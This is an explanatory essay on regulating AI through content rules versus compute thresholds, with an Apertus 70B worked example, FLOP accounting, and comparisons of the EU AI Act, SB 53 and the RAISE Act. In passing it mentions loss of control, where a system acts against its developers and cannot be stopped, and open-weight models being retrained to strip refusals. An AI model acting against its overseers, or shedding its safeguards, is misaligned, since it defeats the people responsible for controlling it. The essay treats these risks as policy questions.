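# Regulating AI by Content or by Compute: Compliance Cost, Innovation and Control of Harm

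## What content rules and compute rules control

AI regulation is the body of law that governs how companies and public bodies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much recent regulation covers large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and image generators, and it uses two kinds of rule. A content rule is a legal duty or ban that depends on what data a model learns from or what it produces, such as a ban on training with certain books or a duty to label synthetic video. A compute rule depends on the computing power ("compute") that somebody uses, owns or rents. Examples include requirements to file a safety report once a training run passes a certain size or to get an export licence for chips.

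Content rules and compute rules appeared at about the same time. China's measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover training data and output. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, required US developers to report on models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains both kinds of rule. Because most jurisdictions end up with some of each, comparing the instruments makes more sense than comparing countries.

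### One model, from data to use

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the language model Apertus 70B in September 2025. It is a convenient example because its developers published nearly everything about how they built it. A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts the next piece of a text well. Apertus 70B has 70 billion parameters.

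*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how its team filtered text from the web. The team ranked websites by how much text they contributed and checked the robots.txt files of up to two million of the largest. A site's owner uses this file to tell automated crawlers what they may copy. If a site had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, the team deleted its pages from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. The team also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers, and in nine languages it removed the 5% of documents that an automatic classifier scored as most toxic.

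A training-data control is a content rule on inputs, such as required licensing, disclosure or removal of certain data before training. The EU AI Act contains two such controls. Developers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy that respects opt-outs from data mining, and they must publish a summary of their training data (*Studying AI Act Mentions*, 2026).

The project next needed chips. The Swiss centre's Alps supercomputer has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 processors, and the 70B training run used between 2,048 and 4,096 of them over several months. The rules that apply at this stage are access controls, which are compute rules on who may buy chips or rent computing power, such as export licences and customer identity checks. They bind chip sellers and cloud companies, which may know nothing about the model. A US export rule can stop a project like this one by blocking the chip purchase,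 before anyone has decided what data to use.

During training, the model processed 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Two more compute rules can apply at this stage. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. The developer may continue past it but must notify someone, run tests or file reports. A compute cap limits how much compute a developer may use for a given purpose, and a developer who reaches it must stop.

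Content rules can also affect training, though less obviously. The Apertus team changed the training objective so that the model skips about 2% of the tokens it would otherwise learn to predict, which makes it hard for the model to memorise whole passages. To test this, the team planted extracts from out-of-copyright books in the training data, some 128 times. On average, the finished model reproduced them no better than extracts it had never seen. The exceptions were texts such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, which also appear across the web in slightly different versions. A ban on reproducing protected text is a rule about output, but the developers dealt with the problem during training. A drafter should therefore classify a rule by what the duty refers to and let developers choose the stage at which they meet it.

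The team then published the weights, making Apertus an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. After release, the relevant rules are mostly output controls, which are content rules on what a model or platform may generate or show, including labels and takedown duties. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter what goes in and what comes out. Meta built a separate model for this filtering, Llama Guard 3, and released it alongside the models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). With open weights the developer has much less control, because a user can retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything. Hernández-Cano and colleagues give this as their reason for filtering the data before training, and they leave resistance to manipulative prompts to whoever runs the model. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a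 download page for the successor model that records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy and lets the team send out updates.

Compute rules mostly stop applying once the model is in use. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing training-compute thresholds and finds that none attaches a duty to inference, the running of a finished model.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. This total is different from the speed of the hardware, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. In an example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100 chip running at its peak of 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in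 a week.

Nobody needs to watch the chips to get a decent estimate. The standard approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations training requires per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

For Apertus 70B, the formula gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, matching the figure Meta reports. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.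 Apertus 70B is below the threshold and Llama 3.1 405B is above it, although they trained on nearly the same amount of text. A model the size of Apertus 70B would have to train on about 24 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

The approximation is rough. Hernández-Cano and colleagues used a short script to add up the operations in each part of their model and got 6.74 × 10^24, about 7% more than the approximation. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For these models, *UberWeb* (2026) includes only the active parameters in the formula, so a model with a very large advertised size can have a fairly modest operation count.

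The other way to count compute is from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the peak speed and the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. *Thomson* (2026) uses this method, which follows the EU's guidance. One late training stage ran on 16 chips for 10,674 seconds, at a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second and an assumed 30% of peak, which comes to 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP. The share of peak speed affects the total a good deal. For the largest model in the same work, the developers replaced the flat 30% with utilisation rates measured on a smaller model, and the total rose about 2.2 times to 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, still far below the EU threshold.

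Whether a compute rule covers Apertus depends on whether it counts the operations the chips could have performed at peak speed or those they did perform. The main training run took around 6 million chip-hours on GH200s, each of which peaks at roughly 10^15 operations per second in the number format the team used. At full speed that would be about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold of 10^25. The chips performed about a third of that, which puts Apertus below the threshold.

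The total also includes later training, because the AI Act's recitals count the compute for all the methods a developer uses to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. For Apertus 1.5, the 70B model was trained on another 2 trillion tokens. By the formula, this added 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, bringing the total to about 7.1 × 10^24.

Some compute rules set thresholds by computing speed instead of total computation. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold for computing clusters at 10^20 operations per second, combined with a minimum network bandwidth. The entire Alps supercomputer would reach about a tenth of that speed at peak.

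Compute caps are so far mainly proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them would prohibit training above a specified amount of compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Only the lowest limit would have made Apertus 70B illegal. One proposal, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would prohibit training above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the EU's reporting and testing duties begin. The effect of a compute rule therefore depends on what it imposes above its threshold as well as on the threshold itself.

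### Six instruments

The table sorts six existing instruments by the kinds of rule they contain.

| Instrument | Content rules | Compute rules |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training data: copyright policy and public data summary. Output: labels on generated content | Threshold: extra duties above 10^25 FLOP |
| California SB 53 | None | Threshold: 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties for firms above $500 million in revenue |
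| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | None | Threshold: 10^26 FLOP, with a similar revenue test |
| China's generative AI measures | Training data: lawful sources, consent for personal data. Output: banned content, labels, removal | None |
| US Take It Down Act | Output: platforms must remove intimate images published without consent, AI-made ones included, within 48 hours of a valid request | None |
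| US chip export controls | None | Access control: licences that depend on chip performance and destination |

Only the EU AI Act puts content rules and compute rules into one text, and there they interlock. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Apertus 70B passes that mark about sixty times over, so its developers owe the copyright policy and the data summary. They owe little else, because the Act spares free and open-source models most of the paperwork as long as they pose no systemic risk, and the presumption of systemic risk turns on compute again. (The Act also bans certain practices outright and regulates high-risk uses such as hiring. Those rules depend on what somebody does with a system, and they are neither content rules nor compute rules in the sense used here.)

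SB 53 and the RAISE Act each pair a compute threshold with an entity-based rule, which is triggered by features of the company, such as revenue or research spending, instead of features of one model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible triggers into four groups: properties of the developer, the cost of building the model, what the model can do in tests, and its impact once people use it. Training compute belongs in the cost group and revenue in the developer group. Revenue and training compute may not rise together, since a small company may train a very large model and a very large company may only be trying AI out.

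Other jurisdictions combine content and compute rules through several laws. California has a separate statute that requires watermarks on the output of certain generative systems, and the US federal government enforces both the Take It Down Act and the chip controls. None of the six instruments contains a compute cap.

### Six tests

Content rules and compute rules are so different that comparing them requires common measures. Six measures cover most of what a drafter has to weigh: fit to the harm, compliance cost, competition, innovation, accountability, and response to incidents.

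Fit to the harm is how closely the cases a rule covers match the cases that do damage. A rule is over-inclusive if it covers harmless cases and under-inclusive if it misses harmful ones. Both errors are likely when a rule relies on a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what the regulator cares about. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds as a first filter, still call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk. Content rules use proxies too. The Apertus team's toxicity filter removed documents based on a classifier's score, and no person read the documents it removed.

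Compliance cost is the money, staff time and material a developer gives up to follow a rule. Honoring opt-outs removed text from Apertus's training data, while counting its compute took a short script. A developer above the EU compute threshold would also have to pay for the evaluations and security required above it. Part of the compliance cost may be fixed, meaning it does not grow with the size of the firm.

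Competition is about who can enter the market and stay in it, while innovation is about what people build and how soon. They need separate tests because a rule could shut out newcomers while established firms keep inventing at the same pace, or slow everyone down equally without changing market shares.

Accountability is whether a rule leaves an identifiable person or company answerable when harm occurs. A harmful output from an open-weight model may involve a chip maker, a computing centre, a developer, someone who retrained the model and a platform that showed the output. A rule can place its duty on any of them, or fail to place it on anyone who can still be held responsible.

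Response to incidents means what authorities and firms can do once something has gone wrong, and how fast they can do it. This depends largely on when the facts become available. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, can get test results only once the model exists, and can learn its effects on the public only after release. The available remedies also change between these stages. A regulator who learns of a training run in advance can ask for precautions, and a platform can take down an image within hours, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

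## Deciding which kind of rule fits the harm

A drafter first has to name the harm, then ask whether it grows with the compute behind a model or depends on particular data, outputs or uses. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count more than 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025 and note that the press calls both Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53 landmark AI laws. Colorado's act addresses biased automated decisions, while SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, and a rule that works against one of these harms would do almost nothing against the other.

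Curl and Rozenshtein give examples of each type of harm but do not measure how any type varies with compute. Sorting harms therefore depends mostly on reasoning about how each one arises.

### Six harms

An output control suits sexual deepfakes because the harm lies in one output, an intimate image of a real person who never agreed to it, and a rule can specify that image directly. A compute threshold would exempt every image generator below it, even though an image from a small model is just as harmful. Drafting gets harder when a law covers deceptive media in general. Whether a fake video of a candidate is a lie or a parody depends on how people share and interpret it. Curl and Rozenshtein report that federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because their breadth could chill satire.

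Whether a model leaks personal data depends on what data it has seen. Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric AI Governance*, use the term "retrieval" for a model giving back information that was in its data. A developer cannot count on a huge dataset to hide a few sensitive records, because models are more likely to memorise unusual items and duplicates than average ones. Removing the records before training therefore makes sense whatever the model's size. But a company can connect a model trained without such records to its customer database, and the model can then reveal records from there. The drafter needs an output control or an ordinary privacy law to address that.

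Copyright infringement also depends on content, but authors may object to two different things. An output control is enough for an author who objects only when a model reproduces the book, but one who objects to unlicensed copying for training needs a training-data control. Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds but would not use them for copyright or privacy, because both risks arise at any amount of training compute. They want copyright and privacy duties to cover every general-purpose model.

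Neither kind of rule works well for biased decisions. Van der Geest (2025), in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, describes a simple risk-profiling algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud. It drew on attributes such as dual nationality and income, and it needed little computing power. People it wrongly flagged suffered unjust debt collection and family separations, and some died by suicide. Such a system would fall far below any compute threshold in force. A training-data control could have kept nationality out of it, but much of the damage came from what officials did with the flags. Heim and Koessler would handle bias in hiring, education and public services mainly through rules on the application, triggered by the type of use. The drafter would still have to define fairness, and Curl and Rozenshtein report at least 21 mathematical definitions, many of them mutually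 exclusive.

Help with biological weapons is the most ambiguous of the six. A general chatbot that coaches a novice through laboratory work relies on broad ability, which tends to grow with compute. Heim and Koessler report that data quality matters much more for specialised tools, such as those that predict protein structure, and that these tools use about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. A threshold low enough to cover them would also cover a large number of developers. Executive Order 14110 set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. By July 2024, researchers estimated that one model had crossed the lower threshold. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense in biology.

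Content rules are also hard to apply to biology. Detailed knowledge of viruses is useful for vaccine research as well as weapons development. A model may also work out something that no document in its training data contains. Gupta and colleagues call this derivation, and give the example of a system that uses introductory physics and chemistry textbooks to produce instructions for a toy rocket. If a model can do that with pathogens, deleting the most dangerous papers would still leave the information it needs in the training data.

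The case for compute rules is strongest for autonomous cyberattack and loss of control, in which a system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. Both require a generally capable model, which no single document or dataset can supply. Output controls depend on guessing the user's purpose, since the same code can find a flaw for a defender or an attacker. The attacker may also be abroad or anonymous, and Curl and Rozenshtein think that control over concentrated infrastructure is more valuable when the law cannot reach the user. An attack on a power grid also leaves little time for remedies afterwards. The case is weaker for phishing, because a modest model can write a convincing phishing email with the same ability it uses to write ordinary marketing copy.

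### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler base their argument about harms from general capability on a chain of correlations. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, and lower loss tends to come with better performance on useful tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and its failures matter more because more people rely on it.

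Heim and Koessler also give practical reasons for using training compute. The figure is available early enough for a regulator to ask for better security during the training run. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. Evading a compute threshold is much harder than faking a poor result on a known test, because with a given set of algorithms, a developer who cuts compute also gets a weaker model. A high threshold also mostly leaves small developers alone, because large training runs are expensive. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in computing and a run of 10^26 about $70 million.

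They admit that each step linking compute to risk is loose. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and ability on a task can jump suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well their targets can defend themselves. In a first-pass ranking of eleven possible metrics, they rate training compute only "medium" for its correlation with risk, the same as the amount and quality of training data. Compute ranks higher overall because it is easier to measure and verify, which is a fair reason for a regulator to prefer it but doesn't make it a better indicator of danger.

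Measuring loss directly would tighten the chain by removing its first link. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. This loss is measured after the first stage of training, so it does not reflect what a model learns in the reinforcement learning that follows, where it gets much of its skill at solving problems and writing code.

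Because compute is a crude proxy, Heim and Koessler argue that the threshold they propose should not decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. It should trigger only cheap, provisional duties, while expensive or permanent ones wait for better evidence from the tests and risk assessment that the threshold triggers. Precautions such as tighter security can start at the threshold, provided the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. The EU AI Act leaves room for this, since a developer above 10^25 FLOP may try to show that its model poses no systemic risk.

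Much of the criticism of compute thresholds is weaker when they serve only as an initial filter. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the purpose of a threshold. A filter can be useful even when the correlation between compute and risk is far too weak to justify a ban. *Beyond Training*, which is more concerned with what happens after training, reaches a similar conclusion, that thresholds are useful for pre-screening but cannot be a whole regulatory regime.

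### The case for looking at data

Gupta and colleagues think regulators are measuring the wrong thing. They argue that a model's abilities come from its design and data together, so a rule based on operation or parameter counts will miss small models with the right data. Their clearest evidence concerns image segmentation, the task of marking which part of a picture shows a given object.

On a standard test called RefCOCO, UniLSeg outscored PaliGemma with about one-eighteenth of the parameters. UniLSeg, from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, has 170 million parameters. PaliGemma, an open model from Google that handles both images and text, has 3 billion. The score is the area that the model's region shares with the correct region, divided by the total area the two regions cover, averaged over the test. UniLSeg scored 81.7 out of 100 and PaliGemma 73.4.

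The finding that a small specialist model can beat a larger generalist at segmentation matters for regulating narrow tools, because segmentation has military uses, including targeting, and a good targeting tool is dangerous at any size. But the finding is weak evidence about compute thresholds. It compares parameter counts, and a small model can use a lot of compute if it trains for long enough. Both models are also almost certainly far below every threshold. By the standard approximation, a model with 3 billion parameters would have to train on more than 500 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, over thirty times as many as Apertus 70B was trained on. The finding also doesn't show whether a small model could plan and carry out a cyberattack, since it covers only the specialist's own task.

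Another of their examples comes closer, because a general-purpose model did worse than a much smaller one at a language task. A version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, specially trained to answer questions from supplied documents, did better at question answering than OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which easily beats the ordinary version of that Llama model. However, the task was still well defined, and somebody had prepared the smaller model for it.

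The case for data-centred regulation is strongest for retrieval. A model is extremely unlikely to produce a particular person's social security number if it never receives that number, and existing laws on private data, classified material and child sexual abuse images already define which records are off limits. The case is weaker for derivation, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that derived content is harder to recognise and may be the greater worry. They also state that their analysis assumes powerful models cannot reason without having memorised information, and that they would revisit the work if this assumption failed.

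Andrew Reddie, one of Gupta's co-authors, later made the argument to lawmakers. In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) want regulators to start from the setting in which a system is used and check whether its training data suit that setting. They imagine a model trained on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals. A clinic in rural sub-Saharan Africa that used it to analyse patient records could get unreliable answers, and nobody could tell this from the model's size. They propose that developers disclose which fields their data cover, where the data came from, how old they are and how the model performs on standard measures of bias. A rating body would then say which uses the model is fit for, and some ratings would expire as the data aged.

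This would help with the clinic, but it is harder to see how it would help when somebody takes a model whose data suit its intended use and turns it to another purpose. Frazier and Reddie seem to accept some of this. They allow that compute can be a rough proxy for capability in edge cases such as autonomous scientific discovery and synthetic biology, and they would keep it as a trigger for a closer look at the data. This puts them closer to Heim and Koessler than the papers' titles suggest. Both pairs want bias dealt with where people use the system. They disagree about whether regulators should first address the routine harms that small models already cause or the rarer, larger ones that might come with the next generation of big models.

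### Upstream rules are blunter

Curl and Rozenshtein describe the AI industry as a chain from chip makers to end users, with cloud companies, data suppliers, model developers, businesses that deploy models and platforms that carry the models' output in between. The further upstream a rule applies, the less the companies it covers know about how the AI will be used, and the more harmless activity it restricts along with the harmful. A chip seller cannot tell whether a customer will design vaccines or malware, but a platform can ban political advertisements made with its AI tools and leave other political speech alone.

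Rules that apply upstream in the AI supply chain are blunt because of that position, whether they govern compute or training data. If a rule removes virology papers from a model's training data, vaccine researchers lose the benefit of them along with would-be attackers. Upstream rules suit the few harms that a regulator can recognise without knowing the context, such as the production of child sexual abuse material. Downstream rules are more precise, but somebody has to watch what people do with the system, which is expensive and intrusive at scale.

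This seems to favour output controls wherever the state can enforce them, though Leicht disagrees in *AI Is Not A Product*. Regulators usually judge a product by its harms, one at a time, and Leicht thinks this method fails for a general-purpose technology. The teaching ability and broad knowledge that make a model a good tutor for children also make it useful to a dangerous criminal, but liability law gives the developer no credit for the benefit to children. Each interest group sees only the harm in its own field and asks for its own restriction, so rules that look precise individually can together place a heavy and confused burden on the model.

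Leicht has other reasons for distrusting rules about outcomes. As AI agents act more independently, it becomes harder to trace their actions back to a decision by a user or developer. Some harms build up across many products without any single release being to blame, as may have happened with smartphones and teenagers' mental health. Product rules also do not cover a model that a developer uses only internally, and loss of control might begin with such a model. Leicht would aim policy at inputs instead, and accepts that this would allow some scams, job losses and crimes that better product rules might have prevented.

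The argument is persuasive where good and bad uses depend on the same ability, but it does not apply to every harm. A platform can delete a sexual deepfake without making an AI tutor worse, and the victim has little reason to tolerate the deepfake for the sake of technological progress. The argument also does not favour compute rules in particular. Leicht's inputs include companies, data and models as well as compute, so it supports a control on training data as much as a chip licence.

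### An invented example

Suppose 10 of 1,000 models could carry out a serious cyberattack. Under a compute rule, the regulator fully inspects the 20 models above a threshold and finds 7 of the dangerous ones. The rule is under-inclusive because it misses the other 3, and over-inclusive because it covers 13 harmless models.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a content rule requires every developer to run a quick test of whether its model produces working attack plans. The test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, so it flags 9 dangerous models and about 50 harmless ones. Most of the flags are false alarms, despite the test's fairly low error rate, because dangerous models are rare. Only about 15% of the flagged models are dangerous, compared with 35% of those above the compute threshold.

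The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest as they were.

| What changes | Compute rule: dangerous models found | Compute rule: harmless models inspected | Content test: dangerous models found | Content test: harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 of 10 | 13 | 9 of 10 | 50 |
| A lower threshold puts 100 models above the line, 9 of them dangerous | 9 of 10 | 91 | 9 of 10 | 50 |
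| Only 2 of the dangerous models are above the line | 2 of 10 | 18 | 9 of 10 | 50 |
| Developers learn to game the test, which now catches half | 7 of 10 | 13 | 5 of 10 | 50 |
| There are 10,000 models, still with 10 dangerous | 7 of 10 | 13 | 9 of 10 | 500 |
| The test wrongly flags only 0.5% | 7 of 10 | 13 | 9 of 10 | 5 |
| The harm is leaked personal data, and 30% of models leak at any size | 6 of 300 | 14 | 270 of 300 | 35 |

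The compute rule works best when danger is rare and concentrated in the largest models, and when developers can fool a quick test more easily than a full inspection. The content test works best when the harm is common or unrelated to model size. In the last row, which roughly matches the case of privacy, the compute rule is nearly useless, while nearly nine in ten of the content test's flags are correct.

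Cost can change which rule looks better in the first row. If a quick test costs 1 unit, a full inspection costs 10, and the regulator inspects every flagged model, the compute rule costs 200 units. The content rule costs about 1,590, with 1,000 for tests and about 590 for inspections. It catches two additional dangerous models for the extra 1,390 units, or about 700 units each. That is a low price if a missed model could shut down a hospital network, but a high one if the worst it could do is embarrass its developer.

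The legal effect of a flag also matters. If a flag only leads to an inspection, a regulator can tolerate 50 false alarms. If it blocks a release, the content rule holds up 50 harmless models and the compute rule holds up 13, and either number would be hard to defend. Heim and Koessler's advice to attach light duties to crude proxies therefore applies to cheap content tests too.

The third row is the most worrying, though nobody knows how many dangerous models fall below a given threshold. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes later stages of training and covers some models at the frontier of capability, though perhaps not the largest. A rule based only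 on compute, with the 10^26 threshold used in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, would miss these models. The gap is likely to widen because the compute needed for a given ability falls each year, by a factor of 16 to 60 according to MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), or by about 3 according to an older estimate.

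## Setting a compute threshold and keeping it current

A drafter setting a compute threshold has to decide which operations count, how high to set the threshold, who counts the operations and who may change the threshold later. The EU, California and New York made these decisions within about two years of each other, and their laws can already treat the same model differently.

### The triggers in the statutes

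Article 51 of the EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". It presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. A developer whose model exceeds this threshold may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk. The Commission's criteria include the model's training data, test results and reach. The Act presumes a wide reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

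California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer cannot argue that a model above the compute threshold should be exempt, and no official can designate a model below it as a frontier model.

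New York's RAISE Act ended up with nearly the same thresholds as California's law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 set a threshold of 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million, and it applied to developers that had spent $100 million in total on such models. Later amendments kept the 10^26 figure and replaced the spending test with California's test of $500 million in revenue.

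The figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order used it as a trigger for reporting until the Secretary of Commerce could set a permanent one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Secretary had done so.

### Which operations count

Developers train large models in several stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text. Reinforcement learning then has it attempt tasks and strengthens the behavior that scored well. Fine-tuning adapts it to a particular use. Developers also generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model.

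Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pretraining compute. They noted that the research linking compute to performance measures pretraining compute. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. Companies also fine-tune the same model so often that recounting each time would be impractical. They acknowledged that improvements after pretraining can raise a model's ability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

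The argument that compute used after pretraining is too small to count is weaker now, because developers get large gains from reinforcement learning and can move compute into it. Suppose a company spends 9 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 exceeds a threshold of 10^26, but the model would fall below the threshold if only pretraining counted. The EU and California both count compute from both stages. California's SB 53 includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

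The AI Act's recitals count synthetic data generation as part of training compute, but SB 53's list does not mention it. Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, so a model with 1 trillion active parameters uses about 10^25 FLOP to generate 5 trillion tokens. If a company trains a small model on that text, the EU count reaches the systemic-risk threshold before the small model's training begins. In California, the company could argue that the count starts with the small model's first training step.

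Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can transfer much of the larger model's ability cheaply. The June 2025 version of RAISE explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. A drafter who wants to cover distilled models should also name them explicitly, because a general phrase such as "material modifications" invites dispute over whether a distilled model counts as a modification.

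Many companies fine-tune models they did not build. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, such a company becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The developers of Apertus 1.5 added about 12% to the compute behind the first version, so an outside firm doing the same work would have taken on none of a provider's duties. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU threshold itself. A company that can neither find out nor estimate the original's compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk.

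The one-third test protects small firms from duties they could not meet. But it is a poor measure of danger, because removing a model's safeguards takes very little compute.

A compute threshold also needs a careful definition of "operation". The AI Act counts floating-point operations, while SB 53 also counts integer operations. Heim and Koessler note that most training now uses floating-point numbers but that this could change. A developer who switched to an integer format could then argue that, read literally, the EU threshold does not count those operations. Neither law adjusts for precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, although chips typically perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast.

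### Who does the counting

Under all three laws, the developer calculates a model's compute. The Commission's guidelines accept either of the methods already described, from the model's design or from the hardware, as long as the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that the exact method was not critical, because the compute behind the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, an error of 30% amounts to about ten weeks of growth. But an error of that size can determine whether a particular model is over a threshold. If a developer estimates 8 × 10^25 FLOP with a margin of 30%, the true figure may be above 10^26.

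A regulator has few ways to notice a wrong compute figure. A developer whose model is above the EU threshold must notify the Commission, which can ask for the underlying information. SB 53 doesn't require developers to file the figure, so a developer that concludes its training compute is below 10^26 operations need not tell anyone.

Outsiders' estimates can be far off. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in backslashN's thread on LessWrong, guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models each took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP of initial training. He lowered his guess after the company disclosed in December 2026 that most of its models that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. A regulator relying on such estimates would have wrongly classified these models as above California's threshold.

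Outside evaluators, as well as cloud companies, could provide independent checks. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access to its internal data. Anthropic also proposes to publish measures that include how it allocates compute. This arrangement is voluntary, so a regulator could not depend on it unless a statute required something similar.

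### How a fixed number goes out of date

Suppose a certain level of ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and training methods become more efficient by a factor of g each year. After t years, the same ability takes 10^26 / g^t FLOP. It falls to 10^25 when g^t equals 10, which gives

t = 1 / log10(g)

If efficiency improves sixfold a year, t is about 1.29 years, or a little over 15 months. The table shows t across the range of estimates, from threefold to 60-fold a year.

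| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for the compute needed to fall tenfold | Compute needed after two years, starting from 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 |

These periods are short compared with the time it takes to pass a law. New York's legislature passed RAISE in June 2025, and the act takes effect in January 2027. At a sixfold yearly gain, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP when the legislators voted will take about 6 × 10^24 by the time the act applies, which is slightly less than Apertus 70B used.

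Lowering the threshold at the same rate would not solve the problem, because a count of operations does not distinguish efficient training from wasteful training. A threshold of 6 × 10^24 operations would cover Apertus 70B along with models that do far more with the same compute, and lowering it further would cover more ordinary models.

Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold instead. If a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years, the cost of a run of 10^25 FLOP would fall from about $7 million in 2024 to $3.5 million in 2026 and less than $2 million in 2028. A fixed threshold would then cover more firms each year, including smaller ones and many whose models had become unremarkable. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raises this objection to a federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety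 Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (90% ranges), with more new models crossing each threshold every year than the year before. Such forecasts depend on outside estimates of training compute. If those estimates were too high for other companies as well as for Anthropic, fewer models will cross the thresholds than forecast.

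Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would keep a regulator's workload manageable, but a developer could not be sure whether the rule applied to its model without knowing how much compute its rivals had used in undisclosed training runs. A model would also fall outside the rule once someone trained a much larger one, even if it remained just as dangerous.

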